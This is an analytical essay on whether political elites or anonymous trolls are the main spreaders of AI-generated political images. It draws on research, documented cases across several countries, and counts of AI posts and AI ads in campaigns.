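# Politicians or trolls: who spreads AI-generated political images, and whom the safeguards are built to stop

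## The claim and four ways to measure a main channel

AI-generated political imagery means pictures or video about politics made or materially altered with generative AI. The term covers a forged clip of a minister confessing to a crime, a campaign poster with a synthetic crowd, and a cartoonish portrait of a president as a superhero. A deepfake is the narrower case that shows a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. Since image generators came into wide use in 2022, researchers, companies and legislators have argued about how much such material harms elections, and rather less about who spreads it.

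That second question has two rival answers. The more familiar one is trolls (anonymous or falsely identified accounts that post to provoke, deceive or earn money) and covert operations (coordinated campaigns, often run for a state, that hide who is behind them). The other is political elites, meaning officeholders, candidates, parties, campaign committees and official government accounts that speak under their own names. On this view, a president with tens of millions of followers does more to spread AI imagery than any number of fake accounts.

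### Where the two pictures came from

The focus on trolls goes back to the 2016 US presidential election, when the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran social media accounts that posed as American citizens and activists. It later emerged that a small minority of users saw most of their posts. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) trace the wider alarm about technology and democracy to that election and the Brexit referendum of the same year. After ChatGPT launched in late 2022, the alarm moved to AI. They quote forecasts of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and cite a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people worried about AI being used to create fake content.

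Popular commentary in 2024 focused on deepfakes that could convincingly show politicians saying things they never said, according to a report from the London School of Economics (LSE). *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India, found that fact-checkers, journalists and officials also expected such deepfakes. Many of them had prepared with detection tools and public training in how to spot a fake.

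The expected flood of AI-generated election misinformation did not arrive. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* reports that the News Literacy Project, which catalogued misinformation about the 2024 US election, found "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-generated content. Cheap fakes need only ordinary editing or a false caption. Simon and Altay concluded that politicians' willingness to lie and break norms had mattered far more than AI. They cite the Indian media entrepreneur Ritu Kapur, who thought India had no need of AI for misinformation because "we have plenty coming from politicians."

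Even if lying politicians did more harm than AI, that doesn't show who posted the AI images, so it doesn't quite support the elite view.

A better precedent for the elite view predates the image generators. *Types, sources, and claims of COVID-19 misinformation*, a 2020 Reuters Institute study by J. Scott Brennen, Felix Simon and two colleagues, covers 225 claims about the coronavirus that fact-checkers rated false or misleading between January and March of that year. Coders marked a claim "top-down" if a high-level politician, celebrity or other prominent figure had produced or spread it, and "bottom-up" if members of the public had. Top-down claims made up 20% of the sample but drew 69% of the social media engagement.

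Those two percentages have different bases. The team could find engagement data for only 145 of the 225 items. Top-down claims made up 15% of those 145 but drew 69% of the engagement, so the gap is wider when both percentages use the same base. The average top-down item drew about 12 or 13 times the engagement of the average bottom-up one. But the finding rests on about 22 top-down items, and a few posts with very high engagement could account for it.

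There are other reasons to be cautious about the 69%. The researchers added up likes, comments and shares but not views, so they did not measure reach, which is how many times people see an item. They could not follow claims into private groups and messaging apps, where a good deal of bottom-up material probably travels. Their prominent figures included celebrities and a technology entrepreneur as well as politicians, and they found no deepfakes in the sample. Their method of counting items and attention separately can be applied to AI imagery, but the 69% figure cannot.

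### Making, first posting, reach and belief

"Main channel" can mean at least four things: the people who make the images, those who post them first, those who spread them widely, or those whose posts change what people believe.

These measures can give opposite answers. Suppose a hundred AI images about an election appear in one week. Anonymous accounts post ninety of them, which get 2,000 views each, and politicians post the other ten, which get a million views each. The anonymous accounts' images get 180,000 views in total and the politicians' images get ten million, or about 98% of all views. A researcher who counts posts will find that anonymous accounts are the main channel, while one who counts views will find that politicians are, and neither will have made a mistake.

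Suppose also that the politicians took all ten of their images from anonymous supporters, who had posted them earlier to almost nobody. In that case, anonymous accounts made every image and posted it first, but the politicians' share of the views is almost unchanged.

Changes in belief are harder to measure. If a politician's followers mostly agree with him already, perhaps one viewer in 10,000 changes her mind, which comes to 1,000 people. If one viewer in a hundred changes her mind after seeing an anonymous image, that comes to 1,800, and the trolls are ahead again. But to get ahead, their images need more than about 56 times the effect per view. The politician's images could easily have the larger effect, since people use elite cues (signals from a known political figure or party) to form their own opinions, and a stranger's picture carries no such signal.

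The example unrealistically gives every anonymous image the same small audience. In practice, a few images get far more views than the rest. If just one of the ninety anonymous images reached ten million views, the politicians' share would drop from 98% to just under half. Any estimate of reach therefore depends on whether the sample includes the few most-viewed images.

Real view counts are about this uneven. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) studied 112 items that the British charity Full Fact had checked between January 2025 and March 2026. Some had a few thousand views and 22 had a million or more. The sample is not random, and the fact-checkers were certain or almost certain of AI's role in only 46 of the items. Still, it shows why views should not be treated as effects. A fake video in which the Conservative MP George Freeman announced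 his defection to Reform UK got around 2,000 views, but the matter came up at Prime Minister's Questions. The team judged that more than half of the items with a million or more views had little or no potential to cause any specific harm.

Simon and Altay similarly distinguish among the production of misinformation, the attention it gets and its power to persuade, and they regard attention as the main bottleneck. Choosing safeguards also requires separating production from first posting. An AI developer can act only when somebody makes an image with its tools, while a platform can act when someone first posts the image or when a large account later shares it.

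Few sources record all of this separately, though the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database comes close. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes separate entries for a deepfake's source and its sharer, including the sharer's occupation and number of followers, as well as views, likes and shares. But the researchers start from English-language news reports and posts about prominent incidents and follow the links from there. This method will find a governor's post but miss most of what little-known users posted the same day, so the database is a poor guide to anyone's share of the total.

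Work on anonymous forums is slanted the other way. *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (2025) covers AI images on /pol/, 4chan's politics board. Of these images, 70% conveyed strong far-right views and 10% showed politicians in exaggerated or demeaning ways. An image that never leaves the board adds to the number of images made but almost nothing to their total reach.

### Where the elite ends

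The definition of a political elite has two parts, a political role and a name attached to the post, and cases with only one of them are hard to classify.

Super PACs are American committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate the spending with a candidate. They have legal names and file public reports, but they do not hold office or stand for election. Celebrities have an audience but no political role. Former officials are a similar case. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues mention a retired US general and former head of Special Operations Command whose post of an AI-altered image of a shooting in Minneapolis got more than nine million views.

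Platform owners are even harder to classify. In February 2025 Elon Musk, who owns X, shared an AI-generated image of a "migrant mob" with axes in a Birmingham hospital, an incident that never happened. Musk was also advising the US president at the time, so a coder could classify him as a celebrity, a platform owner or a government figure. It is sensible to count all these groups separately from political elites, because including them would raise the elite share simply by widening the category.

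The hardest case to classify is an anonymous page run by a politician or a party employee. According to Dutch News' *GroenLinks-PvdA reports PVV MPs over Timmermans AI threats* (2025), the newspaper de Volkskrant identified two sitting MPs of the far-right PVV, Maikel Boon and Patrick Crijns, as the secret managers of a Facebook page that attacked Frans Timmermans, leader of the rival GroenLinks-PvdA. One AI-generated picture showed him in handcuffs. The elite view concerns people who act under their own names, so such a page counts as a troll page even though politicians ran it. However, some unknown part of what researchers count as anonymous is really the work of politicians.

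### To whom a public figure answers

In the Dutch affair, nearly every kind of accountability appeared within a few days. The press exposed the MPs, and GroenLinks-PvdA went to the police. The images had drawn death threats in the comments, and in Universiteit Leiden's *Spreading fake AI-generated images of Frans Timmermans is slander* (2025), the legal scholar Bart Schermer put the limit of free speech at threats and incitement to violence. DutchReview's *Two right-wing PVV MPs caught creating fake AI images of opposition leader* reports that the page went offline and the PVV's leader, Geert Wilders, made a partial apology. Both MPs were candidates in an election that same week, so voters could also hold them to account, though a party-list system makes it easier to punish a party than two men some way down its list.

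Platforms are the remaining body that can hold a politician to account. The Reuters Institute team noted that Twitter, Facebook and YouTube all removed posts by Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, in March 2020 for coronavirus misinformation.

None of this could start until someone identified the people behind the page. Daepp and colleagues also found in their interviews that deterrence depends on being identifiable. Indian influencers and consultants avoided deceptive fakes because they feared arrest, defamation suits and the loss of a reputation they had spent years building. Troll groups and content farms, which can switch identities, had much less to fear. The most important gap in this evidence is that the team interviewed creators only in India, many of whom depend on clients who could leave. A head of government, by contrast, may lose nothing by posting a crude fake that supporters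 enjoy.

### Realistic or not, flattering or not

Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, sort political deepfakes by whether they look realistic and whether they flatter or attack their subject. They applied the scheme to 70 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election, sampled from the incidents database.

| | Flatters its subject | Attacks its subject |
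|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Glowfake (10.1%) | Darkfake (11.6%) |
| Unrealistic | Fanfake (43.5%) | Foefake (34.8%) |

The warnings described darkfakes, which account for about eight items here. Nearly four in five of all the items were unrealistic. The count may understate darkfakes somewhat, since a forgery that fooled everyone would never enter a database of known fakes. Wack and colleagues list officials of both major US parties as users of all four types, with examples ranging from a White House picture of Donald Trump as a Jedi to realistic attack material from Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York.

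Daepp and colleagues instead distinguish between obvious and hidden use of AI. The two schemes mostly agree, but a photorealistic picture with a large AI label, for example, is realistic in the other scheme and obvious in theirs. Their scheme also includes the "auth fake", a serious AI-generated portrayal that the candidate has authorised, such as a speech dubbed into another language.

### How the two threats differ

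Engineers design safeguards around a threat model, which is a description of who may cause harm, by what means and with what resources. In a threat model built around trolls, the adversary has to hide their identity. Indian fact-checkers told Daepp and colleagues that misuse of the voice-cloning service ElevenLabs fell once it charged just a dollar a month, because payment tied users to a real identity. A president doesn't have to worry about being identified, because everyone already knows whose account it is.

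A politician also already has an audience. A troll group must build one, buy one or manipulate a recommendation algorithm to get one, and platforms have years of practice at catching all three. A politician's post goes directly to followers, and reporters often spread it further.

The purpose is usually lawful as well, though the Dutch page is an exception. Politicians want to win votes, promote a policy or make an opponent look silly, as they did long before AI. In Argentina's 2023 election, both main campaigns used AI images for these purposes, and either labeled them or made them too fantastical to fool anyone.

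Politicians also often use obvious fakes, which weakens any defence that works by telling people an image is fake. The Indian consultant Ritwick Shrivastav told Daepp and colleagues that he made a candidate's image cartoonish on purpose, since people who follow the narrative "do not care whether the image is real". Media@LSE's *Seeing is believing* (2025) makes the same point about a picture of Keir Starmer in a rainbow hijab: hardly anyone would take it for a photograph, but its message about politics, race and sexuality is still plain. Using obvious fakes distinguishes politicians from covert operations more than from ordinary trolls, who also post plenty of them. Politicians have an extra reason to prefer them, though, because an obvious fake is easier to defend in court and to the press.

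Finally, the politician who posts an image often did not make it. French internet users made AI videos of Emmanuel Macron singing children's songs and giving make-up tutorials. Simon and Altay recount that Macron compiled them and posted them on TikTok to advertise his AI summit in Paris. If an AI company had barred every politician in France from its video generator, users could still have made all of those clips.

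## Documented cases of politicians posting AI-generated media

Individual incidents provide the most detailed evidence about politicians' use of AI imagery. Reporters usually record who posted an item, what it showed and how the poster answered critics, but less often how many people saw it or whether it carried a label. This section groups cases by how the image was used, because a president drawn as a superhero and a doctored arrest photograph raise different problems even when the same account posts both.

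### Open fantasy

On 2 May 2025, less than two weeks after Pope Francis died, Donald Trump's Truth Social account and the White House's X account posted an AI-generated picture of Trump in papal robes. According to *The AI president* (Tuquero, 2025), a review of Trump's AI posts for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, he replied "They can't take a joke?" when a reporter mentioned offended Catholics. He added that he had nothing to do with the picture and that somebody else had made it. When asked about the use of the official White House account, he shrugged and said, "Somebody did it in fun."

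In February 2025, the White House posted an imitation magazine cover of Trump in a crown with the headline "Long Live The King". In October, during the "No Kings" protests, Trump posted a video that shows him wearing a crown, flying a jet and dumping faeces on the protesters. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, defended the video, saying, "He is using satire to make a point."

Other posts showed opponents under arrest. In July 2025 Trump shared a video of agents dragging and handcuffing Barack Obama while Trump looks on smiling, and about an hour later he shared another video of men in suits handcuffed in front of the Capitol. He also posted an image of Senator Adam Schiff in handcuffs. Although nobody would mistake these posts for news footage, they are harder to defend as jokes than the pope picture, because Trump has authority over the federal agencies that make such arrests.

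The most widely shared of Trump's AI posts between his return to office and October 2025 was a fake video of two Democratic leaders, Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer. Jeffries wears a sombrero and a handlebar moustache, and Schumer says that nobody likes Democrats. Users reshared it 19,400 times on Truth Social alone, and other White House accounts also used it. Tuquero explains that the clip conveyed a false claim that Democrats had shut down the government to give free healthcare to illegal immigrants. A viewer could see that the sombrero was fake and still believe the claim about healthcare. Katherine Ognyanova, a communication researcher at Rutgers University, told PolitiFact that such videos "make a splash" and leave the president free to call them a joke if anyone asks.

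Democrats have copied Trump's style. In August 2025 the press office of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was parodying Trump's posts on X, including their capital letters. One AI image showed the singer Kid Rock, the broadcaster Tucker Carlson and a winged Hulk Hogan praying over Newsom. Newsom said that he was only following the president's example, and that anyone who disliked his posts should worry about Trump's. That is a fair point, but in making it he conceded that an official government account was now posting the same sort of material.

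In March 2025, Spain's conservative People's Party, then in opposition, posted "The Island of Corruption", an AI-generated parody of a reality television show. The video showed a bare-chested Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez on a Caribbean beach with his wife, Begoña Gómez, and associates who faced corruption allegations. The real show films in the Dominican Republic, and the video included that country's map and flag. According to Reuters, the Dominican foreign ministry condemned it as a "vicious" attack, and Sánchez apologised to the country for his opponents' video. The party removed it from X after the Dominican complaint, Dawn reported.

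The party returned to the style before the general election of 29 November 2026. *El PP fa la precampanya del 29-N amb fotomuntatges de Sánchez* (2026), an article on the Catalan news site Ciberpoder, describes four AI items about Sánchez that appeared on the party's national and Madrid accounts between 14 and 17 October, none with a visible label. The first three were a birthday cake for 130 criminal suspects, a fake group photograph in mocking T-shirts, and a video in which Sánchez points a gun at a zombie version of José Luis Ábalos, his former transport minister. The fourth altered a Socialist campaign photograph of Sánchez kissing his wife, replacing her with Ábalos in an orange prison jumpsuit. It had more than 2.8 million views by the following Tuesday.

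The accounts didn't try to pass any of this off as real, and the most popular replies congratulated whoever had made it. The Socialists responded to the fake kiss by posting the original photograph. One user replied with a real photograph from the 1990s of the People's Party leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, on a boat with a drug trafficker. It got 129,000 views, while the party's fake got more than twenty times as many. Replies usually get less attention than the post they answer, so this isn't a fair comparison of fake and real images, but it gives some idea of the advantage a party account starts with.

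### Invented scenes and words for an opponent

A more aggressive use of AI is to show an opponent in a scene that never took place, often speaking. James Talarico, the 2026 Democratic candidate for US Senate in Texas, was a frequent target, and the videos about him differ in how much of their content was invented.

In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for Senate races, published an AI-generated video of Talarico reading posts from X aloud. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, confirms that Talarico wrote the posts but that the footage is fake. The committee has a better defence than most because it did not invent the words, but the producers chose the face, tone of voice and pauses, and viewers may judge a candidate on those as much as on the text.

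The campaign of his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, went further with an ad that shows Talarico taking a crayon to a Bible and claiming that God was originally "non-binary" and not a Christian. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026), a survey of such ads for the news site Axios, quotes the response from Talarico, who had tried to ban deepfakes as a state legislator. He said their makers "are lying about a candidate in this race". The crayon marks the ad as a caricature, and few adults would mistake it for hidden-camera footage. Talarico's objection is to the position it attributes to him.

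Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, isn't a political elite in the sense used here, but its ads drew on the same material. In one, Talarico rolls out a welcome mat at the border to cheers from armed men. Tuquero traces it to his statement that the border should have "a giant welcome mat out front, and a lock on the door". The ad left out the lock. Another ad had him sing happily about changing the gender of children, although he had said that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. The group's AI ads had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by late June. Anyone could have misquoted Talarico without AI, but hiring an actor who looked and sounded like him would have been expensive.

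In Georgia, the Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC aligned with Senate Republicans, ran several ads that showed the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments, a reference to reports about his campaign's spending on hair and makeup. The ads did not disclose the use of AI, and Georgia law did not require them to. Ossoff said they "should come down immediately" and called them a step towards destroying truth in political debate. Like Citizens for Sanity, the fund falls outside the political elite.

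The most inflammatory American ad in Solender's survey came from another super PAC, Front Line Action. It was also among the most carefully labelled, disclosing its use of AI both in writing and aloud. The ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, in a fabricated family photograph and then at a board game with cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". The group defended the ad as "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements" and in records about his associates.

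An October 2026 ad from Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, has a synthetic Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor, announce that the ad "was created with AI, thanks to big, beautiful data centers". The synthetic Shapiro then confesses that he fast-tracked data centres in the state "right after they handed me $5 million in political contributions". The confession is fake, and a viewer who notices the disclosure learns that the footage is synthetic but not whether anybody paid Shapiro the money. Shapiro's spokesman called the ad "cheap, dishonest AI bullshit".

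In New York, the Republican candidate for governor, Bruce Blakeman, opened one of his ads with on-screen text saying his team had asked AI what a truthful ad by Governor Kathy Hochul would look like. The scenes that follow include Hochul at an expensive dinner and a man outside a police station offering her crack. This ad too discloses its use of AI and makes that use part of the attack.

Andrew Cuomo, a former Democratic governor of New York, ran for mayor of New York City as an independent in 2025 after losing the Democratic primary to Zohran Mamdani. That October, his campaign posted an AI-generated video on X in which Mamdani eats rice with his hands and invented criminals praise him, including a Black man shoplifting in a keffiyeh. The campaign deleted the video after accusations of racism. It said a junior staff member had posted an unfinished, unapproved draft by mistake, which would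 still mean the campaign was having the video made.

The cases outside the United States show what happens when the target complains to an official body. In September 2025, the Congress party's branch in the Indian state of Bihar posted an AI video in which Prime Minister Narendra Modi's late mother scolds him in a dream for using her name to win votes. The governing party called the video an insult to a dead woman, while Congress said that a mother correcting her son was no insult. Within about a week, the Patna High Court ordered the video removed.

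In October 2026 Spain's People's Party published a video in which AI doubles of six people linked to the Socialists make confessions that the party had invented. The six included Gómez and the former prime minister José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero. *El PP defiende su vídeo 'deepfake' contra el PSOE* (Barrionuevo, 2026) reports that the party's spokesman, Borja Sémper, praised the video's originality. El Español's *Si cobrar mordidas es de zurdos, soy zurdo* (2026) reports that the party also claimed a right to satire.

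Three sets of complaints followed:

- The Socialist party went to the national electoral board and asked it to refer the video to prosecutors. On 19 November the board refused. It found no breach of the transparency that parties owe voters, as reported by Aduriz (2026), in *La Junta Electoral abre expediente a Tellado por pedir el voto*. At the same time it opened proceedings against Miguel Tellado of the People's Party for asking for votes outside the permitted period.
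- Leire Díez, a former Socialist party member, filed a criminal complaint over her double's claim to have hired thugs against a judge. The journalist Alexis Sánchez (2026), in *Leire Díez se querella contra el PP por el vídeo manipulado*, lists the alleged offences as slander, an attack on her moral integrity and digital impersonation. She also wanted the video taken down, according to The Objective's *Leire Díez se querella contra el PP por el vídeo con IA* (2026). By mid-November a civil court in Madrid had called the party to a conciliation hearing, as Crónica Central's *Un juzgado cita al PP a conciliación por un vídeo de IA* (2026) reports.
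- Gómez complained of harassment, since her double spoke an invented line about her university chair. On 3 December a judge declined to take up the case. Público's *Una jueza rechaza la denuncia de Begoña Gómez al PP* (2026) quotes her finding that there had been no harassment or humiliation and no crime of any kind. The judge treated the video as political criticism that freedom of expression protects, according to Barrionuevo (2026), in *El juzgado inadmite la denuncia de Begoña Gómez contra el PP*.

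This closely resembles the fake that the early warnings described, with realistic faces and voices, admissions of wrongdoing, and an election five weeks away. The difference is that a major party published it on its own account and kept defending it. The party was accountable in the sense that everyone knew whom to sue. But the ruling on Gómez's complaint came four days after the vote, and neither the board nor the judge found that the party had done anything wrong.

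### False endorsements and invented people

Images can also misrepresent who supports a candidate. In August 2024, Trump posted a set of images on Truth Social with the words "I accept!" One showed Taylor Swift dressed as Uncle Sam and urging people to vote for him, though she had not endorsed anyone. Others showed crowds of young women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts. At least some of the images were AI-generated, and one came from a post that carried the word "satire". Trump told an interviewer that he knew nothing about the images except that other people had made them.

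Of these cases, the fake Taylor Swift endorsement has the clearest sign of an effect, which was the opposite of what the poster wanted. On 10 September Swift endorsed Kamala Harris, writing that the fake had stirred her fears about AI and persuaded her to be open about how she would really vote. She might have endorsed Harris anyway, since she had supported the Democratic ticket in 2020. Still, a famous person can correct a false endorsement in front of a large audience.

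Before Poland's presidential election in May 2025, politicians from the Law and Justice party used an AI-generated image of attractive, fair-haired women who supposedly backed their candidate, Karol Nawrocki. The European Digital Media Observatory, a network of fact-checkers and researchers, describes this and several similar cases in *How the European far-right is using AI-generated content to engage voters*. Because the women were invented, no real woman could deny backing Nawrocki or complain that the party had stolen her face, and a fact-checker could only report that the women did not exist.

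The AfD (Alternative for Germany), a far-right party, made heavy use of AI-generated images and video of invented people in the German campaign of early 2025. One video on the X account of its co-leader, Alice Weidel, asked viewers if they remembered how beautiful Germany once was. The scenes were AI-generated and included a blue-eyed toddler among Christmas lights and a young woman walking home safely at night. Other AI-generated images from the party showed migrants as threatening dark-skinned men.

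These are not deepfakes, because they show no real person or event, and political advertising has long used models and actors. But the video may still be deceptive, because it presents invented scenes as memories. Other European politicians have shown imagined futures instead, which are at least openly predictions. Silvia Sardone of Italy's League, for example, shared an AI video of "Milan in 2050" with Islamic flags on its monuments and its churches turned into mosques, and asked whether people wanted this. According to EDMO, most of the images it examined had an unclear label or none.

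### Altered and synthetic pictures presented as photographs

On 22 January 2026, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest at a church in Minnesota. The Homeland Security Secretary, Kristi Noem, posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong's expression is neutral. The White House then posted a picture in which she is sobbing, with a caption in capitals calling her a "far-left agitator". CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* describes the two pictures as otherwise identical.

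The picture was highly realistic and had no watermark or other sign of alteration, according to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*. When reporters asked for comment, the White House sent them a link to a spokesperson's post. Mediaite's *The White House Confirms It Altered Photo of Arrested Protester* quotes the post: "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." The next day, Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest (Fortune, 2026).

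Calling the picture a meme repeats Trump's defence of the papal robes image, but that defence doesn't fit here. A meme works when people recognise the joke, and nothing marked this image as one. It also showed a person the same government was prosecuting, and misrepresented how she had behaved in custody. Fortune contrasts it with the cartoonish visuals the administration had posted until then.

The public learned of the alteration quickly because Noem had already posted the original. If only the White House's version had been public, Levy Armstrong would have had to rely on her video and her word to dispute an official account. A realistic alteration of a routine photograph could easily go unnoticed if no other copy were in circulation.

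Trump has also dismissed apparently real footage as AI-generated. In September 2025, a video appeared to show someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. Tuquero recounts that an official told *Time* magazine it showed a contractor at work, while Trump told reporters it was AI. "If something happens really bad, just blame AI," Trump said. Researchers call the advantage from dismissing real evidence as fake the "liar's dividend." A government that posts convincing fakes presumably makes that excuse more believable, because its audience has seen what the tools can do.

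Italy's League party posted real news stories about crimes by migrants or Muslims with AI-generated images of the people involved, presented as if they were press photographs. It often pixelated the faces. EDMO points out that this made the images look more credible, because newspapers blur faces to protect the privacy of real people. Opposition parties complained to the Italian communications regulator in April 2025, and the League replied that all its images were based on facts.

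That reply resembles the one Front Line Action gave in Michigan. In both cases, the poster points to a true story and treats the picture as an illustration of it. But a reader who sees what seems to be a photograph of an attacker takes it as evidence about him, including what he looks like. Those details came from the League's image generator, not the news report.

Smaller alterations can serve a similar purpose. Ismael Sirio is a People's Party deputy in the Madrid regional assembly and runs the local party's online communications. In October 2026 he posted a video that began with Sánchez's real televised announcement of the election. AI widened the shot to show Sirio standing beside him. Sirio turns to the camera and warns that "this guy" wants to lead Spain into dictatorship, and the video ends with an instruction not to vote by post. Ciberpoder compares it with AI videos from anonymous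 accounts that pushed a similar story about postal votes and fraud in the same weeks, but Sirio's video showed a deputy's face and used the party's hashtags.

### Sharing without checking, or without caring

In October 2024, after Hurricane Helene hit the south-eastern United States, an AI-generated picture of a crying girl in a boat with a puppy spread as proof that the federal response had failed. Amy Kremer, who represented Georgia on the Republican National Committee, posted it. When users told her it was fake, she wrote that she didn't know where it came from and that it didn't matter. She left it up because she thought it stood for what people were going through. Senator Mike Lee of Utah also posted the picture but later deleted it.

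In June 2025, Ronald dela Rosa, a Philippine senator and ally of the Duterte family, shared a video of two AI-generated students who criticised the impeachment of Vice-President Sara Duterte as unfair. He praised the young people for understanding events. Like Kremer, he answered critics by saying that he had wanted to share the point the video made.

The senator's defence would be reasonable for an essay, which can be just as sound without a named author. It works badly for a video of two students that mattered only as a sign of what young Filipinos thought. Because the students were synthetic, he is left with only his own opinion and invented support for it. Kremer's argument has the same flaw, although real children did suffer in the storm.

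Outsiders usually cannot establish whether a politician who posted an AI-generated image knew it was fake. In March 2024 Joanna Lichocka, a Law and Justice member of the Polish parliament, shared an AI-generated picture that supposedly showed a farmers' protest then under way. She may have thought it was a photograph. Santiago Abascal, the leader of Spain's far-right Vox party, spread an image of half-naked old people in Paris that fact-checkers found was AI-generated, according to a headline alongside Crónica Central's *El PSOE anuncia posibles acciones legales contra el PP* (2026). The headline does not indicate whether Abascal believed the image was real.

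In September 2025, Trump posted a fake Fox News segment in which he appears to promote "medbeds", which a popular conspiracy theory claims can cure diseases. He later deleted it. Trump would have known without a fact-checker whether he had ever made that speech. His press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said he likes to share memes and videos and repost what he sees from others. She also said he often posts directly, which makes it harder to blame an aide.

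### The cases together

The table lists fifteen of these cases. A dash stands for an unknown.

| Case | Label and known spread | Poster's answer | Withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump as pope and as king, 2025 | — | A joke; satire; somebody else made it | No |
| Newsom's parody images, August 2025 | — | Following Trump's example | No |
| People's Party, "Island of Corruption", March 2025 | — | — | Yes, after Dominican protest |
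| Republican Senate committee, Talarico reading posts, March 2026 | — | — | — |
| Paxton, Talarico with a Bible, 2026 | — | — | — |
| Senate Leadership Fund (super PAC), Ossoff ads, 2026 | No label | — | — |
| Garrity, fake Shapiro, October 2026 | Disclosure in the fake governor's lines | — | — |
| Cuomo, Mamdani ad, October 2025 | — | Staff member's mistake | Yes |
| People's Party, false confessions, October 2026 | — | Satire; originality | Board and judge rejected complaints; Díez wanted it removed |
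| Congress party in Bihar, Modi's mother, September 2025 | — | No insult intended | Court ordered removal |
| Trump, Swift images, August 2024 | "Satire" on one image | Other people made them | — |
| White House, Levy Armstrong, January 2026 | No label | "The memes will continue" | — |
| League, crime pictures, 2025 | Mostly unlabelled | Based on facts | — |
| Kremer, Helene child, October 2024 | No label | Origin doesn't matter | No |
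| Dela Rosa, student video, June 2025 | — | The point is what counts | — |

Few of the posters apologised or admitted a mistake, and Cuomo's campaign did so only by blaming an employee. One post was taken down after a foreign government protested, and another after a judge ordered it. These cases fit poorly with the idea that people who post under their own names will be careful because they have reputations to lose.

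The cases show that heads of government, candidates, party committees and official accounts in several countries openly post AI imagery, and that some of it is realistic and false. They cannot show that politicians post more of it than anyone else, because reporters probably would not have covered the pope picture if an account with few followers had posted it.

Comparisons between parties are equally unreliable. EDMO set out to study the European far right and PolitiFact's review covered Trump, so their findings don't show that other politicians post less AI-generated media. The American ads come mostly from one election season in which reporters were already looking for deepfakes. Ciberpoder acknowledges that nobody has counted AI posts by party in Spain, and that it described the People's Party as the heaviest user based on what happened to be visible. Correcting for this requires a count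 from a complete feed or ad archive, including the posts that no journalist noticed.

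## Counts of AI imagery in official feeds, campaigns and paid ads

Journalists have counted AI posts most closely on Donald Trump's feed. Tuquero, writing for PolitiFact, reviewed his Truth Social account from his inauguration in January 2025 to late October and found 36 posts that used AI. Twenty-one promoted or sensationalised Trump and his administration, 12 degraded his opponents and three pushed a policy message. One of those three used an AI picture of the Statue of Liberty wearing a sign that read "gift from a foreign nation" to answer criticism of his accepting a luxury jet from Qatar. The White House's X account, which had 2.9 million followers, posted AI material at least 14 times in the same period.

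The thirty-six posts over nine months average about one every eight days. They appeared about once every eleven days until 2 September, then rose to one every three or four days, with fifteen posts after that date.

The Financial Times made a similar count for 2026, reprinted in The Irish Times (2026). By late May, Trump had posted more than 2,700 times that year, and at least 75 of the posts appeared to contain AI-generated images or video. He posted 57 of these in the first three weeks of May and eight in April, which leaves ten for January to March. The newspaper said its conservative method was likely to produce an undercount.

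Seventy-five of Trump's 2,700 posts used AI, which is less than 3%. Only about half of the 2,700 contained any image or video, so the AI share of his visual posts was nearer 6%. The share rose sharply in May. NPR's *Trump's Truth Social lays bare narrow obsessions of an extremely online president* puts his total for January to April at 2,249 posts, and subtracting that from 2,700 leaves roughly 450 for the first three weeks of May. About one in eight of those used AI, compared with fewer than one in a hundred from January to April. The subtraction is rough because the two newsrooms collected the posts separately, but no plausible error would remove a jump of that size.

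It is harder to tell whether the jump was a lasting change of habit. On 9 May Trump's account posted two AI images nine seconds apart and several more over the next 16 minutes. One evening of such posting can make up a good part of a month's total. The White House told NPR that staff publish some of the posts, so Trump may not have chosen every image.

NPR also noticed that Trump often posts a video taken from X, then immediately quotes his own post alongside a screenshot of the original. One video can therefore produce two posts, so a count of distinct images would probably be lower than a count of posts.

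Neither count measures reach. NPR cites polling from around the 2024 election in which 6% of people used Truth Social for news at least weekly, compared with 30% for X. Trump's Truth Social account had 12.6 million followers in May 2026. His second most shared AI post there as of October 2025, which showed him in a pin-stripe suit and fedora, had 14,600 reshares. When he shared an AI image from Benjamin Netanyahu's X account that showed Trump wearing a Nobel Peace Prize medal, his Truth Social post got more than 6,000 reposts and 31,000 likes. Those figures leave out everyone who saw the picture on Netanyahu's account or in the news.

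### Paid advertising

The main count of AI in American political ads comes from the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a team of political scientists that tracks campaign advertising. The researchers followed news reports of AI ads, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer and watched for deepfakes in the ads they tracked. They later looked for other AI visuals. Their list covers broadcast and streaming television and digital platforms, and includes ads that AI only "enhanced". Their spending estimates come from AdImpact, a commercial ad-tracking firm.

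The totals below are cumulative. The October figures come from *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | AI ads | Spending | Republican share of ads | Democratic share of ads | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
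| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |

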